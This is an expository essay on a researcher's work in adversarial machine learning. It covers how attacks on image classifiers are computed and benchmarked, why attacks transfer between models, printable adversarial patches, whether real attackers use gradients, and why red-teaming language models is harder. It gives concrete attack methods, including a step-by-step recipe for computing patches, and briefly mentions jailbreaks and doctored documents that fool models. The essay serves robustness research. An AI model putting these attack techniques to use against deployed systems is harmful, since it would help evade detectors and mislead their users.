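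Pintor also co-authored *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024). The ℓ0 norm counts the changed values, so it has no useful derivative. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth formula, Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), in which each term is zero for an unchanged value and close to one for any sizeable change. After every step, the attack also erases changes below a threshold, which it raises while the model misclassifies the input and lowers while the model classifies it correctly. On the CIFAR-10 model that was hardest to attack in the paper's tests, σ-zero typically needed to change 32 of the 3,072 values, while FMN needed to change 52.

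Rony had led the work on DDN, so he and Cinà each had an attack of their own at the top of a ranking. This makes outside replication more valuable, though it doesn't by itself show bias. Anyone can check the result because the code is public.

### The same attack in different libraries

The most practical finding for testers was that an attack's score can depend heavily on whose code they run. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm, the original APGD scored 90.9%, but the ART library's version scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to ART's default of restarting the attack from five random points, while the original uses one. The restarts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. Part of the drop therefore comes from AttackBench's rules, and a tester who uses a single fixed budget and no cap on passes might not see it.

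Another default, the loss function, made a similar difference on ImageNet. In ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% with the DLR loss used in AdvLib, a library Rony co-wrote, and 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss used in the original code.

Some implementations had bugs. Foolbox's version of FMN for ℓ0 crashed during the projection step. The original BB code crashed unless every image in a batch started out misclassified, and the Torchattacks version of DeepFool, an older attack, could fail because of an indexing error.

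In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short paper for an Italian conference, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and warn that certification based on flawed attacks may be invalid. They advise testers to check an attack's code before relying on it.

The "best attack" in AttackBench is only the best of those tested, so if all of them miss a small perturbation, an attack can score 100% and still overestimate robustness. New attacks keep appearing. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), for example, describes an attack that raised models' error rates by 1.6% and 2.8% more than two versions of APGD did. It tested the attacks only at fixed budgets, so its results don't convert into an AttackBench score.

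### Combining attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, which means that different attacks did best on different images. A tester can therefore gain by running several, but must decide how to divide the computing time among them. Scionis and colleagues use a program that starts with no passes assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack most improves the average optimality for the added computation. They built their combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

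FMN received 800 of the first 4,000 passes in ℓ∞, a few hundred in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and none in ℓ2. Its method of resizing the budget did better than FMN itself when Scionis and colleagues built the method into APGD. The resulting minimum-norm version of APGD received most of the passes in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack over the whole robustness curve on all 13 test models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. But this comparison favors the combinations, because it measured results against the best result from the same pool of attacks they draw on. On a more neutral measure, robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, but only 5 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack also used fewer passes, averaging at most about 7,000 per image on any of these models, though it gives only one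 point on the curve.

The whole curve matters because defences may rank differently at different budgets. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. They propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical defence that is as robust on each image as the best real one. The ranking still depends heavily on the norm, and the model that came first in ℓ∞ was 16th in ℓ2. The area also doesn't show whether a defence is strong against small or large perturbations, so a tester interested in a particular budget should look at the curve itself.

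All the attacks in the pool need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not faithfully test defences with obfuscated gradients. *Less is More?*, an earlier study by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, shows how much that can matter. Pintor was fourth of the five authors of the study, which was presented at a conference in Bali in July 2025. The researchers switched parts of AutoAttack on and off and tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using three adversarially trained models and one with the k-Winners-Take-All defence. The table gives the share of images on which the ℓ∞ attacks succeeded, with the average number of passes per image in brackets.

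| Attacks run | An adversarially trained model | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% (196) | 64.3% (142) |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% (1,440) | 75.6% (629) |
| + FAB | 32.2% (3,290) | 75.6% (1,267) |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% (6,683) | 86.5% (1,818) |

On the three adversarially trained models, the two APGD versions accounted for practically all of the attacks' success, and the other two attacks multiplied the computation for almost no gain. Random starting points and EoT typically changed the success rate on these models by 0.1 percentage points or less, and did not always raise it. EoT's small effect is unsurprising because these models had no randomness to average out. On k-Winners-Take-All, however, Square Attack added about 11 percentage points because it does not use derivatives.

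AutoAttack runs its attacks in a fixed order, which Melis and colleagues kept, and gives each attack only the images that earlier ones failed to break. Their results therefore show that FAB adds little after APGD, but not that it is a weak attack. They recommend the two APGD versions for ordinary robust models and the full set when a tester suspects obfuscated gradients. The indicators can provide grounds for that suspicion. For example, I2, which checks for random gradients, was triggered by k-Winners-Take-All.

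## How much do laboratory attacks say about real systems?

In her December 2023 talk in Padua, *Where ML Security Is Broken and How to Fix It*, Pintor described three "bugs" in her field. The first two were that attacks were slow and hard to configure, which FMN addresses, and that testers lacked debugging tools, which the Indicators provide. The third was that researchers usually craft perturbations under ideal conditions. Outside the laboratory, an attacker may have no access to the model, and the perturbation has to stay effective in the physical world or leave a program working.

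She and Cinà had given a talk with the same title in July 2022 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science meeting centre in Germany. In their abstract, published in Biggio, Carlini and colleagues' seminar report *Security of Machine Learning*, they partly blamed the pressure to "publish or perish" for research that favours numbers over quality. They also criticised leading work on data poisoning, which they said relied on unrealistic assumptions or did not scale to real production systems.

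### Why an attack on one model works on another

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains when an attack prepared on a surrogate model also fools the real target. Pintor was third author of the study, which the team presented in 2019 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

In this study the loss, ℓ, measures how wrong the target is, so the attacker tries to raise it. (FMN's loss runs the other way.) For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient. The attacker knows only the surrogate's gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best available move is to spend the whole budget ε in that direction, which gives

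Δℓ ≈ ε × ‖∇ℓ‖₂ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the budget is 0.5, the target gradient has length 2 and cos θ is 0.3, the target's loss rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. An attacker with full access would follow the target's own gradient, so cos θ would be 1 and the loss would rise by 1.0. The attacker with the surrogate would need a perturbation more than three times as large to match that.

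A cosine of 0.3 is still far better than chance. For images of 784 pixels, the size used in the study, two random directions typically have a cosine about 0.04 above or below zero. A surrogate can also be useless even if its derivatives match the target's at all but one pixel. In the four-pixel example, the target's derivatives are 2, −1, 3 and −2. If the surrogate's are 2, −1, −3 and −2, the cosine is zero, because 4 + 1 − 9 + 4 = 0, and an ℓ2 attack prepared on the surrogate would leave the target's score unchanged.

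The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identified. The size of the target's gradient determines how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and the cosine determines how much of that vulnerability an attack built on a given surrogate can exploit. The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss depends on its particular training data. Demontis and colleagues measured this by training the surrogate on ten different samples and calculating the variance of its loss at the same point. A very flexible model has bumps in its loss that come from chance features of its training data. An attack that ends on one of these bumps probably won't work on a model trained on other data.

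To test this, they trained models to tell handwritten eights from nines. The targets and surrogates learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target. They trained a simple and a complex version of each of six learning algorithms, mostly by changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model smooth. Among the models they could attack directly, the simple version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Simple models also made better surrogates on average, and surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well.

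Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool here. One tree contained a rule that classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 and as a nine otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much harder to fool in a second experiment, on Android malware. The attacker could add at most 30 features to an app and remove none, so that the malware would still run. These few changes rarely affected every tree. The other main findings also held in this experiment.

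For poisoning attacks, the best surrogate was usually about as complex as the target. On face photographs, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the small training sets.

Minimum-norm attacks such as FMN are a poor choice for transfer because they find a point just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie slightly further out. Demontis and colleagues instead used the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible.

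An attacker cannot calculate the cosine without the target's gradient, and neither can a tester who uses a surrogate because the target's gradients are unusable, the situation Pintor's thesis addresses. Both must rely on the rule of thumb that attacks built on a simple, strongly regularised surrogate are the most likely to fool a trained model. The evidence for that rule comes from small models, such as the neural networks in the digit experiment, which had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

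### Attacks that can be printed

An attacker who wants to fool a camera can't adjust every pixel of the image, but can put a sticker, called an adversarial patch, on an object. The patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so the usual limit on the size of changes doesn't apply. Computing a patch takes a long time and careful tuning, so *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten precomputed patches for others to reuse. The journal *Pattern Recognition* published the work in 2023.

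Each patch is a square of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and has a target class such as "banana" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Start from a random pattern and a set of 20 training photographs.
2. Paste the pattern onto a photograph, rotated by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted by up to 68 pixels from the centre.
3. Show the result to three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet) and add up their losses for the target class.
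4. Change the pattern in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat for 5,000 passes through the photographs.

The random placement keeps the patch from depending on one position, and the use of three networks keeps it from relying on features peculiar to one model. Pintor and colleagues then pasted each of the ten patches onto 5,000 test photographs and tested 127 models on the resulting 50,000 images. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent.

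| Model | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Images assigned to the patch's target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 |
| ResNet18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained by Salman and colleagues | 64.1 | 48.6 | 0.3 |
| The more accurate of two models by Yalniz and colleagues, trained on much more data | 83.8 | 77.4 | 0.8 |

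On the 12 unseen models that Pintor and colleagues report in detail, the patches lowered accuracy by 6 to 38 percentage points, but at most 10.6% of images were assigned to the class the attacker wanted. Any patch would cause some of this drop, because it hides part of the picture. The random patches they tested as a control lowered accuracy less.

Adversarially trained models almost never gave the attacker's answer, but the three in the detailed comparison still lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy. Their advantage was smaller than against the kind of perturbation they were trained on. Pintor and colleagues conclude that defences have become too specialised to current benchmarks, such as ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, and that researchers should test them against a wider range of attacks.

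A model that withstands these ten patches may still fail against a patch computed specifically for it, so Pintor and colleagues offer the dataset as a quick first check and recommend direct attacks for an accurate result. The patches also cover only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The test is weaker evidence about the physical world than the word "printable" suggests. Pintor's Padua slides show physical patches, but all the results for the 127 models come from patches pasted into image files, with no printer, camera or change of light. Pintor and colleagues also kept the patch the same size, although in their example of a sign seen from an approaching car, the patch would have to work at many sizes.

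### Do real attackers use optimisation?

In her Padua talk, Pintor showed a timeline of defences and the papers that broke them. Later, under the heading "Provocations", she asked, "Do we want to spend the next 10 years like this?" She also asked whether the problem would be relevant in ten years, and what would become of the field if evidence of optimised attacks remained unclear.

Her slides support two different readings of that evidence. An early slide describes attacks against AI as "pervasive", but its examples (glasses that fool face recognition, altered road signs, hidden voice commands and modified malware) all come from researchers. They show that such attacks are possible, but not whether criminals use them.

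Others at the Dagstuhl seminar had the same doubt. Kathrin Grosse, then a postdoctoral researcher at Cagliari, presented interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139. She and her colleagues had found some real cases of poisoning and evasion, though neither seemed frequent. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of discussions at the seminar, reports that participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

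Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system had flagged some 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

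This is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. A good attack makes the detector confidently wrong, so a page that did this would not have been among the pages it was uncertain about. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)" as their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their argument from cost is more convincing. An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, and real systems put several obstacles in front of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and that the early ones, not all of which used machine learning, blocked most attacks. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that engineering a tool to produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace was the expensive part, not the optimisation. Coding agents have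 since made this engineering much cheaper, so cost probably protects these systems less than it did.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to measure the effort an attack takes. A working group at Dagstuhl that included Carlini and Brendel chose the number of queries to the model as the most widely useful measure. Apruzzese and colleagues, two of whom had been in that group, examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team used only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

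*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that detect network intrusions. It repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients, and concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against such attacks outweigh their benefits in this field. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), however, argues that an attacker can do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best. The search is otherwise much the same. On this view, a gradient-based test remains useful even if no attacker ever computes a gradient, because it shows what one might eventually find by trial and error.

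Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger. Papers on attacks that only query a model have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than published results suggested. It attributed the difference to several common mistakes in the published experiments. Pintor's Indicators would not catch these mistakes, because they test for errors that make a model seem too strong.

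Another Dagstuhl group, which included Cinà, considered why researchers rarely test real systems. Owners seldom give access, and testing without permission can lead to legal trouble. Such tests also bring little academic reward, because once the owner fixes the flaw, nobody can repeat the experiment or improve on it. The group complained that researchers instead rely on benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR. That criticism applies to much of Pintor's work, including FMN and most of the evidence for the Indicators.

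### Language models make testing harder

By early 2025, much of the field had moved to language models. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. They point out that even the "toy" problem of small image perturbations remains largely unsolved, and argue that the newer problems are worse in three respects.

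Success is harder to define for attacks on language models than for earlier attacks on image classifiers, which succeeded if the model misclassified the image. A language model fails when it produces something "harmful", which has no formal definition, and researchers often leave the judgement to another language model that can itself be wrong or open to attack. There is also no natural equivalent of the budget ε, since any text may count as an attack.

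The worst case is also harder to find for language models. Gradients work poorly on words, which cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Automated attacks outperformed people on images, but Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks on language models than programs did. This weakens the basis of Pintor's method, because the Indicators diagnose a numerical search, and there is no comparable way to check whether a person has tried hard enough. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce.

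Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that the problems look harder only because researchers have stopped simplifying them. They recommend that every paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they favour small, formally defined problems of the kind Pintor works on, and argue that a field unable to solve these is unlikely to solve vaguer ones. This argument gives her a reason to continue even if real attackers never use optimisation, but it also means she should not present the results as measurements of real-world risk.

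Pintor has herself co-authored research on attacks that get language models to answer requests they are supposed to refuse.

### Updating models, and detecting fakes

In Padua, Pintor suggested that her field's methods might also help companies with ordinary problems, such as models that need frequent retraining, are hard to update or have to learn from badly labelled data.

She had worked on one such problem at Dagstuhl, in a group with Biggio, Lea Schönherr and Thorsten Eisenhofer. Malware detectors get worse with time because malware constantly changes, partly because malware writers look for the detectors' blind spots. Retraining a detector on all samples takes a lot of computation and requires storing the old data, while training it only on new samples makes it forget the old ones. Continual learning is meant to avoid both problems, but the group noted that researchers usually judged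 it by average accuracy, which can hide new mistakes. For example, if the old detector classifies 90 of 100 files correctly and the new one 93, the new one may have corrected seven errors and introduced four. If those four files are malicious, the new detector misses malware that the old one caught.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), which Pintor co-authored, applies the same idea to attacks. A new model may have higher robust accuracy than the old one and still misclassify adversarial examples that the old one resisted. The paper proposes fine-tuning the new model with adversarial training while penalising any loss of robustness on examples that the old model handled correctly. This is useful whether or not attackers compute gradients, because an owner who has told customers that a flaw is fixed does not want it to return in the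 next version.

Pintor returned to the method behind ImageNet-Patch in *RAID* (2025), a co-authored paper that tests programs for detecting AI-generated images. The researchers altered images from four text-to-image models to fool seven detectors at once, producing a dataset of 216,000 adversarial images. They then tried the dataset on detectors they had not used to make it, and every one performed worse. They describe failure on RAID as a strong sign that a detector is not robust, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is robust, as with the patches.

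Laboratory conditions are more realistic for attacks on detectors of generated images than for printed patches. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph has a motive to fool the detector and controls every pixel of the file, although a website may compress the image after upload. Someone who submits a doctored document for a model to read also has a motive to fool the model and controls the file. Pintor studied this kind of attack with Karatzas in a 2025 preprint.
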